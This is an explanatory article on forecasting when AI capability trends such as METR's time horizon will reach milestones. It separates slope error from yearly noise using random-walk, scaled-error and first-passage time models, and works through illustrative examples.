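# Slope error and yearly noise in forecasts of when AI will reach capability milestones

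## Forecasting a milestone by extending a trend

A trend forecast of AI progress extends the past growth of some measure of AI capability to find the date when the trend first reaches a chosen level. The level is called the milestone, and the date is called the crossing date. Demographers and technology researchers have long made forecasts this way, and most of the statistics for judging such forecasts comes from their fields.

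The assumed growth can be wrong in two ways. Slope error is the gap between the assumed and the true average yearly growth, and it is the same in every year of the forecast. Yearly noise is the part of a year's growth that is independent of other years. It can make single years fast or slow even when the assumed average is right, and its effect on the level remains afterwards. A forecaster who confuses the two will publish a date range of the wrong width, and will then revise it too much or too little after a surprising year.

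### From a measure to a date

A capability trend is a measure of AI ability plotted against time. The best-known one comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

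To measure it, METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from one-second multiple-choice questions to jobs of around 30 hours. Skilled people did most of them against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length. AI models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and METR scored every run as a success or a failure. For each model it fitted the curve

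p = σ(β(log H − log t)),

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, σ is the logistic function, which climbs in an S-shape from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals H the bracket is zero and p is one half, so H is the model's 50% horizon. A two-hour horizon is therefore a statement about difficulty. It does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours, and in fact, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

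The next step is to take logarithms, which turns steady exponential growth into a straight line. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from 50 to 100. With base-2 logarithms, the slope of the line is the number of doublings per year, and its inverse is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to the horizons of models from 2019 to early 2025 and found a doubling time of 212 days. Linear and hyperbolic curves fitted much worse. METR also decided against a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing, so small differences in the data would have greatly changed the estimated ceiling.

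Then comes the threshold. Kwa and colleagues chose one month, which they counted as 167 working hours because people cannot work around the clock. Their reasoning was partly that a month is about when new employees finish settling in and start to earn their keep, so an AI with that horizon might pick up the background to a job as a new employee does. If H₀ is today's horizon, M the milestone and D the doubling time, the wait until the crossing date is

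h = D × log₂(M / H₀),

that is, the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to go. The letter h stands for the lead time, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about.

The same line also gives the expected level on a fixed date. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra started from a best measured horizon of about five hours and extended it at the long-run pace of a little under two doublings a year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). This gave a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of the year, just under twelve months ahead. Recent growth had looked faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours.

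Within weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the series and noted that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. In the newest instalment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues introduce much longer and more open-ended tasks. They also note, in the rest of the title, that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding.

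### Why the slope matters most

The formula for the wait has two uncertain inputs, the doubling time and the starting horizon, and the wait is more sensitive to the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues showed this with a now-dated example that used the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's model o1 and a doubling time of 218 days. A one-month horizon is about eight doublings above 39 minutes, so the crossing date fell about 4.8 years after o1's release. A doubling time twice as long would delay that date by another 4.8 years, while a starting horizon half as long would delay it by only 0.6 years.

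This is because the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings left before the milestone, while an error in the starting horizon adds or removes a fixed number of doublings. Halving the starting horizon adds one doubling, which delays the date by 218 days. An error in the starting horizon alone would delay the date by 4.8 years only if o1's true horizon were about nine seconds.

The comparison slightly overstates the effect of slope error, since a doubling time is much less likely than a horizon to be wrong by a factor of two. METR's uncertainty about the doubling time was roughly a fifth either way. A fifth of 4.8 years is about one year, which is still more than the 0.6 years from a twofold error in the horizon, but not eight times as much. Slope error also matters less as the milestone gets closer. Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, was fewer than four doublings from one month, so an error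 of a fifth in the doubling time equals about three quarters of one doubling. The uncertainty about that model's horizon was larger than this in both directions. Slope error is the larger of the two when the milestone is many doublings away, as it usually is when people ask for a date.

### Two five-year histories

Suppose a forecaster starts from a horizon of 39 minutes and expects eight doublings in five years, or 1.6 a year, so that the one-month milestone arrives at the end of year five. These numbers are invented but close to METR's example. In two possible histories, growth differs from the forecast by 20% every year. The slow history has 1.28 doublings every year, while the alternating history switches between 1.28 and 1.92, starting with 1.28.

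| End of year | Horizon on the assumed trend | Slow history | Alternating history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 hours | 1.6 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 2 | 6.0 hours | 3.8 hours | 6.0 hours |
| 3 | 18 hours | 9.3 hours | 15 hours |
| 4 | 55 hours | 23 hours | 55 hours |
| 5 | 167 hours | 55 hours | 134 hours |

At the forecast date, the slow history has reached only a third of the milestone. It crosses the milestone after six and a quarter years, fifteen months late. The alternating history is nearly there at the forecast date, and because its next year is fast, it crosses about two months late. If it had begun with a fast year, it would have crossed two months early. The forecaster's error was the same size every year in both histories, and nobody could have told them apart at the end of year one.

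The slow history shows slope error alone. The alternating history represents yearly noise, but it is too regular, because independent years would not reliably alternate between fast and slow. If a coin toss decided whether each year ran 20% fast or 20% slow, one five-year history in 32 would consist entirely of slow years and would match the slow column of the table exactly. The best guess for year six would still be 1.6 doublings if those slow years were due to chance, but 1.28 if the slope was wrong all along. In both cases, the level stays lower after a slow year unless later years happen to run fast.

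Progress has been visibly faster in some years than in others. In the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time on METR's tasks at around 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, or 2.7, 2.0 and 1.7 doublings per year. The two fast years might be noise around an unchanged slope, or they might equally mean that 1.7 was the wrong slope to extend. These two readings lead to very different dates for a milestone several doublings away.

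### When the measurement is off

Slope error and yearly noise both concern how fast ability really grows. Measurement error is the gap between a model's measured and true ability, and it does not carry forward to later models. If METR overrates one model, that does not make the next one more capable, whereas a year of unusually fast growth makes every later model more capable.

The gap between the estimated and true horizon can be large for a single model. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the 2025 paper's main authors said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates. METR (2026) reported in a March note that fixing one modelling mistake cut the horizons of recent models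 by up to 20%.

This affects the slope much less. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a set that happens to be easy raises all models' horizons together, which moves the trend line up without changing its slope. A reanalysis from late November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a 218-day doubling time, that shifts the crossing date by about nine months.

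An error that grows with task length is more harmful to a forecast because it changes the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would cause such an error, but the available data could not test this. Task length may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of 228 tasks and 26 AIs, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between human times of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models that improved at a steady pace would seem to improve quickly across the flat range and more slowly after it.

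Cotra's forecast shows how hard it can be to separate measurement error from a fast year. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 came with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end is barely above her five-hour starting point, and the high end is far above the 40 hours she had given as her 80th percentile for the end of the year. Cotra did not take the exact number literally, but she still judged her software engineering forecasts much too conservative.

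### Whether the milestone is the right one

A forecast could use the right slope, cover only average years, and rest on perfect measurements of every model, yet still date a milestone that few people care about. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. The people who set the task lengths started without background on the work, like a new hire or a freelancer. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix five real issues in METR's code as the staff who maintained it.

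In the January 2026 note, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If both grow at the same pace, visual computer use stays five to seven doublings behind, which is three to four years at one doubling every 218 days. That delay is larger than most plausible errors in the software trend.

Evidence from real jobs supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own work, including the two that top its capabilities index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met its standard for an employee. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI's staff use AI to compare a benchmark-style horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 with one inside the company that is about 133 times shorter, or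 some 12 minutes. He also argues that the gap is widening.

The second claim, that the gap is widening, matters more for forecasting a date. A constant gap delays the milestone by a fixed amount, but a widening gap means that progress on real work follows a line with a lower slope, so correcting the starting level won't fix the forecast. Naam has little evidence so far that the gap is widening. The internal growth he cites covers June to October 2026, and the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction from Epoch AI's index, not a METR measurement. Kwa and colleagues found no such widening in 2025, when success rates rose about as fast on their messier tasks as on their tidier ones. But none of those tasks scored above 8 on their 16-point messiness scale, and they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

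## How the two errors grow with lead time

The yearly misses of 0.32 doublings added up to 1.6 doublings in the slow history, but to only 0.32 in the alternating one. If a coin toss decided the direction of each year's miss, some misses would cancel, and the standard deviation of the five-year total would be 0.32 × √5, or about 0.7 doublings.

A real forecast contains both slope error, which repeats every year and grows in proportion to the lead time, and yearly noise, which is independent from year to year and grows with the square root of the lead time.

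### The error of a random walk with drift

The simplest model with both errors is a random walk with drift, a series that each year adds a constant average growth and an independent shock. Let y be the level of the capability measure on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so that one unit is one doubling. Then

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the true average yearly growth and n(t) is the shock in year t, which is the yearly noise. The shocks average out to zero and have variance K². (Variance is the average squared size of an error, and the standard deviation is its square root.)

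Applying this rule h times gives the level h years from now:

y(t+h) = y(t) + hμ + n(t+1) + … + n(t+h).

The forecaster cannot foresee the shocks and does not know μ, so they put in an estimate, μ̂, and forecast y(t) + hμ̂. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome removes today's level and leaves

error = h(μ − μ̂) + [n(t+1) + … + n(t+h)].

This is h times the slope error, plus the sum of h yearly shocks.

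To get the variance, take the two parts in turn. Multiplying the slope error by h multiplies its variance by h². The shocks are independent, so their variances simply add up to hK². There is no cross term, because the slope estimate depends only on past shocks, which are independent of future ones. If V is the variance of the slope error,

variance = h²V + hK².

The two parts are equal at h = K²/V. If the standard deviation of the slope error is a third of that of the yearly noise, V is a ninth of K², so noise accounts for most of the error up to nine years ahead and slope error accounts for most of it after that. Slope error accounts for most of the error at long enough lead times, however small V is.

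The econometrician Michael Sampson made this separation in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals* (1991). He showed that the variance of a random-walk forecast grows in proportion to the lead time h if the forecaster knows the true slope, but eventually in proportion to h² if they have to estimate it.

### When departures from the trend do not last

The other common model is a straight line with scatter around it:

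y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t).

It looks almost the same, but an unusually good year raises the level for that year only, and the next year starts from the trend line again. In the terms used so far, this is a trend with measurement error and no yearly noise. Kwa and colleagues fitted a regression of this type to METR's time horizons.

If the forecaster knows the line exactly, the error at any lead time is a single year's scatter, with the same variance twenty years ahead as one year ahead. Estimating the line makes the variance grow, but slowly. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, give it as approximately

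s²(1 + 4/T + 12h/T² + 12h²/T³),

where s² is the variance of the scatter and T is the number of yearly observations. With ten years of data, the variance ten years ahead is 3.8 times that of a single year's scatter. For a random walk with the same amount of data, it is 20 times the variance of a single year's shock.

Sampson found that the variance grows with h² under both models when the slope is estimated, and concluded that the two become indistinguishable in the long run. Clements and Hendry confirmed the algebra but pointed out that the result holds only if the length of the record stays fixed as the lead time grows. The variance does not grow with h² if forecasters require a record as long as the lead time, such as twenty years of data to forecast twenty years ahead. AI forecasters can't lengthen their record this way before making a forecast today, because METR's series starts in 2019.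 Sampson's result therefore applies to their forecasts of distant milestones.

Clements and Hendry also worked out what happens when a forecaster picks the wrong model. If the truth is a line with scatter, and the forecaster knows the slope but starts from the latest observation as if the series were a random walk, the error variance is twice that of the right model at every lead time. The added error doesn't grow with lead time because the scatter in the starting point enters the forecast only once. An AI forecaster who starts from one overrated model makes this fairly harmless mistake.

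The opposite mistake is to fit a line when shocks accumulate. This makes the central forecast only moderately worse, with a variance about a fifth larger at long lead times. It does far more damage to the stated uncertainty, which comes out much too small. In a simulation with 100 periods of data, Clements and Hendry found that the usual regression formula gave the slope a standard error of 0.043 percentage points, while the estimated slopes varied across simulated histories by 0.51, twelve times as much. The formula treats the 100 departures from the line as 100 independent pieces of evidence. In a random walk, though, most of this year's departure is carried forward from last year's, so the data contain much less evidence than the formula assumes.

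AI capability is probably closer to the random walk. A training method discovered in a fast year is still available in the next one, and developers build on it. A tight confidence interval around a regression slope is therefore weak evidence that the slope is right.

### A slope estimated from past years

The general formula does not specify V. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) specifies it for the cost of technologies such as computer chips and solar panels. The paper treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift and estimates the slope as the average of the last m yearly changes.

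That average has a curious property. When the yearly changes are added up, every level in the middle of the record cancels, leaving

μ̂ = [y(t) − y(t−m)] / m.

Under this model, the estimate of the slope depends only on the first and last levels. A longer record improves the estimate, but more AI releases in between improve it only by helping to measure those two levels more accurately.

The average of m independent shocks has variance K²/m, so V = K²/m, and the variance of the forecast becomes

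K²(h + h²/m).

The h term is the accumulated yearly noise, and the h²/m term is the slope error. They are equal when the lead time matches the length of the record (h = m), because the past m years and the next m years are equally noisy samples of the same average growth. METR had about six years of data when it first published its trend. With six yearly changes, slope error makes up a third of the variance three years ahead, half at six years and two thirds at twelve.

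K² multiplies both terms, so it doesn't change the share of error that comes from each. A noisy trend has more total error than a quiet one of the same length, but the proportions are the same. In this version, slope error is past yearly noise that the forecaster has mistaken for part of the trend.

Some standard software leaves out the slope term. According to the documentation of *rw_model*, a random-walk function for the programming language R, its standard errors include uncertainty in the estimated drift, but R's general time-series routine leaves that uncertainty out when fitting the equivalent model. With six yearly changes and a five-year forecast, the omission makes the range about a quarter too narrow but doesn't change the central forecast.

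### Short records and linked years

The forecaster has to estimate K as well, usually from the same few yearly changes. If those years happened to be alike, the estimate will be too low and the forecast range too narrow. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by replacing the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which is also bell-shaped but gives more weight to large errors, especially when the record is short.

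With six yearly changes, a 95% range must extend 2.57 estimated standard deviations either side of the central forecast, compared with 1.96 under the normal distribution. For m yearly changes, the mean squared error, in units of the estimated variance, rises by a factor of (m−1)/(m−3), which is 1.67 for six changes, 1.07 for 33, and not finite for three. The correction widens the range by the same proportion at all lead times, so unlike slope error it doesn't matter more for distant milestones.

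A further complication is that fast years may come in runs. Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock spill over into the following year:

growth in year t = μ + v(t) + θv(t−1),

where v(t) is the new shock and θ is the fraction of last year's shock that returns. If θ is positive, a fast year tends to precede another fast year, and there is less cancelling. They found that θ = 0.63 best matched the errors of past forecasts for 53 technologies. At that value, growth in neighbouring years has a correlation of about 0.45, while years further apart have none.

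Spillovers between years barely affect a forecast one year ahead, but over long lead times they nearly double the variance of the forecast error, compared with independent shocks of the same yearly size. The error from yearly noise grows, and so does the slope error, because the spillovers also make the average of past changes a less reliable guide to the slope.

The effect on a single forecast can be large. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in the price of solar modules, which had fallen by about 10% a year with yearly noise of about 15%. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Setting θ to zero in their formula, a calculation that is not in their paper, lowers the chance to a little over 1%.

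This may not all be spillover. When Farmer and Lafond averaged the values of θ estimated from each technology's own history, they got only 0.25. They had chosen 0.63 because it made the predicted errors as large as the observed ones, so it may also be compensating for other faults in the model.

Spillover between neighbouring years makes the yearly noise accumulate faster, but that part of the variance still grows roughly in proportion to h. To grow with h², as slope error does, it would need a correlation that never fades, so that the error in year one is as closely related to the error in year ten as to the error in year two.

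### Alho's scaled model of error

Such a correlation is the central feature of a model that the Finnish statistician Juha Alho developed for population forecasts. Keilman (2009), in *Scaled model for error & UPE*, a set of lecture notes, describes how it works. Leaving out the details about age groups, the error in the growth forecast for year t is

S(η + δ(t)).

S sets the size of a typical one-year error. The slope error is Sη, where η has the same value in every year of the forecast. The yearly noise is Sδ(t), where δ(t) takes a new, independent value each year.

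The variance of η is κ, and the variance of δ is 1 − κ. These add up to one, so the standard deviation of a one-year error is S for any value of κ, and κ is the share of one year's error variance that comes from slope error. It is also the correlation between the errors of any two years, since they have only η in common.

Adding up h years gives a total error of S[hη + δ(1) + … + δ(h)]. If S is constant, the variance is

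S²[κh² + (1 − κ)h].

This is the random-walk formula with V = S²κ and K² = S²(1 − κ). The slope and noise parts are equal at h = (1 − κ)/κ, which is one year for κ = 0.5, four for κ = 0.2 and nineteen for κ = 0.05.

Keilman describes the model with constant S as a random walk with a random drift. When κ = 0, the drift is certain and only yearly noise remains. His definition keeps κ below one, but the limiting case κ = 1, in which every year repeats the same error, is useful for comparison. Alho's full model also lets S change from year to year, which would suit a forecaster who expects AI progress to become more erratic.

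### A running example

Suppose a capability measure grows by an average of 3 doublings a year (one every four months), and a one-year forecast has a standard error of 0.9 doublings. These numbers are illustrative, although 3 is close to the 2.7 doublings that ryan_greenblatt gave for METR's measure in 2025. The central forecast after five years is 15 doublings. Its standard deviation depends on κ, as shown below.

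| Lead time | Central forecast (doublings) | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 years | 6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 years | 9 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 5 years | 15 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 years | 30 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 9.0 |

The standard deviation is the same in all three columns at one year. By five years, it is about 2.0 doublings for κ = 0, 3.5 for κ = 0.5 and 4.5 for κ = 1. Each extra doubling is another factor of two, so if the errors follow a normal distribution, the top of an 80% range at five years is about 36, 490 or 3,000 times the bottom, respectively.

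The middle column ends up closer to κ = 1 than to κ = 0. Slope error and yearly noise contribute equally to its variance at one year, but slope error's share rises to five sixths by five years. A forecaster who judged from one-year errors that the two matter equally would be badly wrong about a five-year forecast.

We can therefore also estimate S, but not κ, from a long list of one-year-ahead forecasts scored only by the size of their errors. The shortest lead time that helps is two years, where the variance is 2 + 2κ times the one-year variance, so it doubles if κ = 0 and quadruples if κ = 1.

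The choice of κ matters most when κ is small. At five years, raising κ from 0 to 0.1 widens the range by 18%, whereas raising it from 0.9 to 1 widens it by only 4%. The effect of raising κ from 0 to 0.1 grows with lead time. Graziani and Keilman (2010), in *The sensitivity of the Scaled Model of Error*, tested this increase for birth rates in a full simulation of Italy's population from 2009. It widened the 80% range for the number of children per woman by 27% in 2015 and made it two and a half times as wide in 2050. The simple formula predicts a range 22% wider in 2015 and 2.2 times as wide in 2050, so it captures most of the widening in a much more complicated model.

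### Where the value of κ comes from

One way to get κ is from the length of the record. Farmer and Lafond's formula for independent shocks is a special case of Alho's, with

κ = 1/(m + 1).

Six yearly changes give κ = 1/7, or about 0.14. In the running example, the standard deviation at five years is then 2.5 doublings, not much above the 2.0 for a slope known exactly. The shortest possible record, a single yearly change, gives κ = 0.5, so a higher κ requires some reason besides a short record to think the slope could be wrong.

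R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post by the statistician Rob Hyndman, lists at least four sources of uncertainty in a time-series forecast. The formula h + h²/m covers two of them, the random errors and the estimated parameters, but not the choice of model or whether the future will continue to behave like the past. Hyndman had measured the effect of such omissions for one popular family of models and found that ranges meant to contain 95% of outcomes might contain only 71% to 87%.

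Some demographers have therefore set κ partly by judgment. For a joint forecast of 18 European countries, the data on death rates alone would have given an average κ close to zero. Graziani and Keilman report that the forecasters thought this unreasonable because it ignored possible changes in the mortality trend. The forecasters chose 0.05, while an earlier analysis for Finland had given 0.15.

In Graziani and Keilman's simulation, raising the value from 0 to 0.05 had little effect in the short run but a large one in the long run. The standard deviation of Italian men's life expectancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77 years for 2015 and from 1.8 to 3.8 years for 2050. About half of the stated uncertainty for 2050 therefore came from the choice of 0.05, a judgment that the historical data had not supported.

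This is hard to avoid. In *Bayesian Long-Run Prediction in Time Series Models*, Koop, Osiewalski and Steel showed that a forecaster's prior assumptions, stated as probabilities before looking at the data, can make little difference to the conclusions drawn from past data but a large difference to predictions. Two forecasters may fit the same AI trend about equally well, agree about next year and still disagree widely about a milestone ten years off. Setting κ to zero is no more neutral than choosing another value, because it amounts to claiming that the slope is known exactly.

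The two ways of choosing κ also respond differently to new data. Slope error from a short record shrinks as the record grows. After six more years, a forecaster who had six yearly changes has twelve, and κ falls from 1/7 to 1/13. A κ chosen by judgment doesn't fall at a set rate. If it reflects the worry that AI progress will stop following its past trend, six more years on trend may ease that worry a little, but the sample-size formula can't be used to calculate by how much.

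## From error in the level to error in the date

A level forecast predicts how capable AI will be on a given date, while a milestone forecast predicts when AI will reach a given level. Dividing the error in the level by the trend's slope gives the approximate error in the date. If a trend that climbs 3 doublings a year is 3 doublings short of its expected level, it is about a year late.

For a milestone 15 doublings away in the running example, dividing the five-year standard deviations by 3 gives date errors of about 0.7, 1.2 and 1.5 years for κ = 0, 0.5 and 1.

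This conversion works well for yearly noise but badly for slope error. Suppose the true slope is 1.85 doublings a year instead of the expected 3. After five years the trend is 5.8 doublings below the forecast, and at its true slope it needs another 3.1 years to reach the level forecast for year five. The conversion gives only 1.9 years because it assumes the trend will climb at the expected pace.

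### When only the slope is uncertain

Let D be the distance to the milestone in doublings. If growth is the same every year, the crossing date is D divided by the true slope. A slope with a mean of 3 doublings a year and a standard deviation of 0.9 has an 80% range of 1.85 to 4.15. The 80% range for a milestone 15 doublings away is therefore 3.6 years (15/4.15) to 8.1 years (15/1.85).

The median is five years, and the range extends from 1.4 years before it to 3.1 years after it. The range is uneven because equal errors in the slope have unequal effects on the date. One extra doubling a year brings the milestone forward by 15 months, while one fewer delays it by 30 months. About 5% of slopes are below 1.5 doublings a year, which puts the milestone more than ten years away.

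The 80% range for any milestone runs from 72% to 162% of the central estimate of the wait, so a milestone twice as far away has a range twice as wide in years.

Part of the late tail comes from putting a bell curve on the slope. Putting it instead on the doubling time, centred on four months with the same 30% standard deviation, would give a symmetric range from 3.1 to 6.9 years. A bell curve on the logarithm of the slope gives 3.4 to 7.3 years. A few years of data are hardly enough to tell these curves apart, yet the choice between them moves the late end of the range by more than a year.

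### When only the years are noisy

Now suppose the forecaster knows the slope exactly and only the yearly noise is uncertain. The usual model is a Wiener process with drift, the continuous-time version of the random walk, in which each year's variance builds up through tiny independent steps. The time when the process first reaches a fixed level follows the inverse Gaussian (or Wald) distribution.

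*Absent without leave; a neuroenergetic theory of mind wandering* illustrates how random steps make arrival times vary. Its example is a walk that takes one step every millisecond, forward with probability 2/3 and backward with probability 1/3, until it is 75 steps ahead of where it started. The average speed is a third of a step per millisecond, so the average arrival time is 225 milliseconds, but some walks arrive after 100 milliseconds and others after more than 400.

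With a noise variance of b per year and a slope of μ, the crossing date has

mean D/μ and standard deviation √(Db/μ³).

The square root appears because the durations of separate stretches of the climb are independent, so their variances add. Fifteen doublings are five stretches of three doublings, so the variance is five times that of one stretch and the standard deviation is √5 times as large. In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.30 years for a milestone 3 doublings away and 0.67 years for one 15 doublings away. As a share of the wait, it falls from 30% to 13%.

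Aalen and Gjessing (2001), in *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate*, give the probability that the crossing has happened by time t. In the notation used here, it is

Φ((μt − D)/√(bt)) + exp(2Dμ/b) × Φ(−(μt + D)/√(bt)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The first term is the chance that the level is above the milestone at time t. The second is the chance that it crossed earlier and has since fallen back. For 15 doublings at 4.2 years, the terms are about 9.7% and 1.1%.

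Setting the total to 10% and then to 90% gives an 80% range of 4.2 to 5.9 years. The chance of waiting more than ten years is below one in ten million, compared with about 5% when slope error is the only error.

It makes no difference whether the forecaster works with the measure itself or its logarithm. Aalen and Gjessing point out that an exponentially growing process reaches a level at the moment its logarithm reaches the logarithm of that level.

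### Both errors at once

Reliability engineers face a closely related problem when they measure a component's wear and forecast when it will reach the level that counts as failure. *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis* (2026) separates two causes of uncertainty. Imperfect manufacturing gives each unit its own rate of wear, and each unit's wear also varies over time, which the paper models as a Wiener process.

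*A novel Wiener process model with measurement errors for degradation analysis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard version, in which each unit's wear rate is constant but unknown and the rates are normally distributed across units. The variance of the wear then has the same form as the variance of a capability forecast.

The crossing-date distribution follows in two steps. For any particular slope, the date is inverse Gaussian. Averaging those distributions over all possible slopes, weighted by their probability, gives the density

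f(t) = D/√(2πt³(at + b)) × exp(−(D − μt)²/(2t(at + b))).

The symbols are:

- t is the time from now to the crossing, in years.
- f(t) is the probability density at that time, so that f(t) multiplied by a short interval is the chance of crossing within it.
- D is the distance to the milestone, in doublings.
- μ is the mean of the slope distribution, in doublings per year.
- a is the variance of the slope around that mean, which is the variance of the slope error.
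- b is the variance that yearly noise adds each year.

In the exponent, D − μt is the distance that would remain at time t under the central forecast, and t(at + b) = at² + bt is the variance of the level at that time. Setting a to zero gives the inverse Gaussian density, and setting b to zero gives the density of D divided by a normally distributed slope. In terms of κ, a = S²κ and b = S²(1 − κ).

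Aalen and Gjessing print this density and credit it to Whitmore (1986) and Aalen (1994). They set the noise variance to one, which loses nothing, since dividing D and μ by √b and a by b converts any other case to theirs. They also give the probability that the crossing has not happened by time t. With b restored, it is

Φ((D − μt)/√(at² + bt)) − exp(2Dμ/b + 2aD²/b²) × Φ(−(D + μt + 2aDt/b)/√(at² + bt)).

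In the running example, a and b are both 0.405 when κ = 0.5. The table shows the resulting 80% ranges in years, and the ranges for the two extreme cases. All of these ranges come from the example's invented numbers, not from a published AI forecast.

| Distance | Central wait | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 doublings | 1 year | 0.66 to 1.40 | 0.69 to 1.49 | 0.72 to 1.62 |
| 15 doublings | 5 years | 4.2 to 5.9 | 3.8 to 7.0 | 3.6 to 8.1 |
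| 30 doublings | 10 years | 8.8 to 11.2 | 7.7 to 13.9 | 7.2 to 16.2 |

Three doublings, an eightfold gain, would take a 21-hour time horizon to about the one-month milestone. At that distance, κ has little effect on the range of dates. The early end of the range is slightly earlier with noise alone than with slope error alone, because the two errors are the same size at one year and noise is larger before then.

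At 15 doublings, κ mainly affects the late end of the range. Raising κ from 0 to 1 moves the early end about seven months earlier and the late end more than two years later. People who disagree about κ can therefore roughly agree on how early the milestone might arrive but disagree widely on how late it might arrive.

The formula for the combined case is hard to compute directly. With κ = 0.5 and 15 doublings, its second term multiplies e¹³³³, which is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, by an extremely small probability. The product is always below 0.8 percentage points, so a forecaster can drop the term and find the dates when the level forecast has a 10% and a 90% chance of being above the milestone. Wang and colleagues use this shortcut for their failure times. It is less accurate for near milestones. At 3 doublings, the missing term can reach about 3 percentage points for κ =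 0.5 and 6 for κ = 0.

Reliability engineers can estimate a directly by testing many lasers and measuring how much their rates of wear differ. AI forecasters can't borrow this method because AI has only one history. For them, a describes the forecaster's uncertainty about the slope of that history.

Crossing dates alone also reveal little about a, even when there are many. Aalen and Gjessing fitted the model to the survival times of 193 people with throat cancer, treating tumour size and general condition as signs of how far the disease was from the fatal level. They estimated the slope variance at 0.061, with a standard error of 0.080. In *Modeling across-trial variability in the Wald drift rate parameter*, Steingroever, Wabersich and Wagenmakers (2020) used a similar model to simulate 120 reaction times for each participant, and accurately recovered every parameter except the slope variance.

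The choice of model matters most when data are scarce. In *Mis-specification Analysis of Linear Degradation Models*, a study prompted by measurements of lasers, Peng and Tseng examined a model with both kinds of variation. Using the wrong form of the model had little effect on predictions of the average time to failure when samples were large, but the effect was not negligible when samples were small and tests were short. AI forecasts resemble the second case because there are few trends and each is short.

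### The chance of never arriving

A normal distribution for the slope always gives some probability to zero or negative growth. If the true slope is zero or negative and there is no yearly noise, AI never reaches the milestone. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.9, the probability of such a slope is about 1 in 2,300. For κ = 0.5, it is about 1 in a million, because less of the one-year error comes from the slope.

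Statisticians call a distribution like this defective, because its probabilities over all finite dates add up to less than one. Aalen and Gjessing note that such distributions are useful in medicine, where they are called cure models, because some patients never have the event.

Mazzolo (2023), in *First-passage time of a Brownian motion*, notes that the inverse Gaussian density adds up to one only if the drift is not negative. If the drift is negative, yearly noise can still carry ability to the milestone, with probability exp(−2D|μ|/b). If ability fell by an average of 0.1 doublings a year and b were 0.405, 23% of histories would still reach a milestone 3 doublings away, but fewer than 0.1% would reach one 15 doublings away.

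The chance of never reaching the milestone rises quickly with slope uncertainty. If the standard deviation of the slope were 1.8 instead of 0.9, that chance would be about 5%, and the late end of the 80% range would be nearly 22 years. The 5% is a poor estimate of the chance that AI progress will stop, because it depends on the far tail of a bell curve that the forecaster probably chose for convenience. A forecaster who takes a permanent halt seriously should give it a separate probability.

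Someone who thinks negative growth is impossible can choose a slope distribution that excludes it. Steingroever and colleagues try a normal distribution cut off at zero and a gamma distribution, which covers only positive values. With either one, the crossing is certain to happen eventually.

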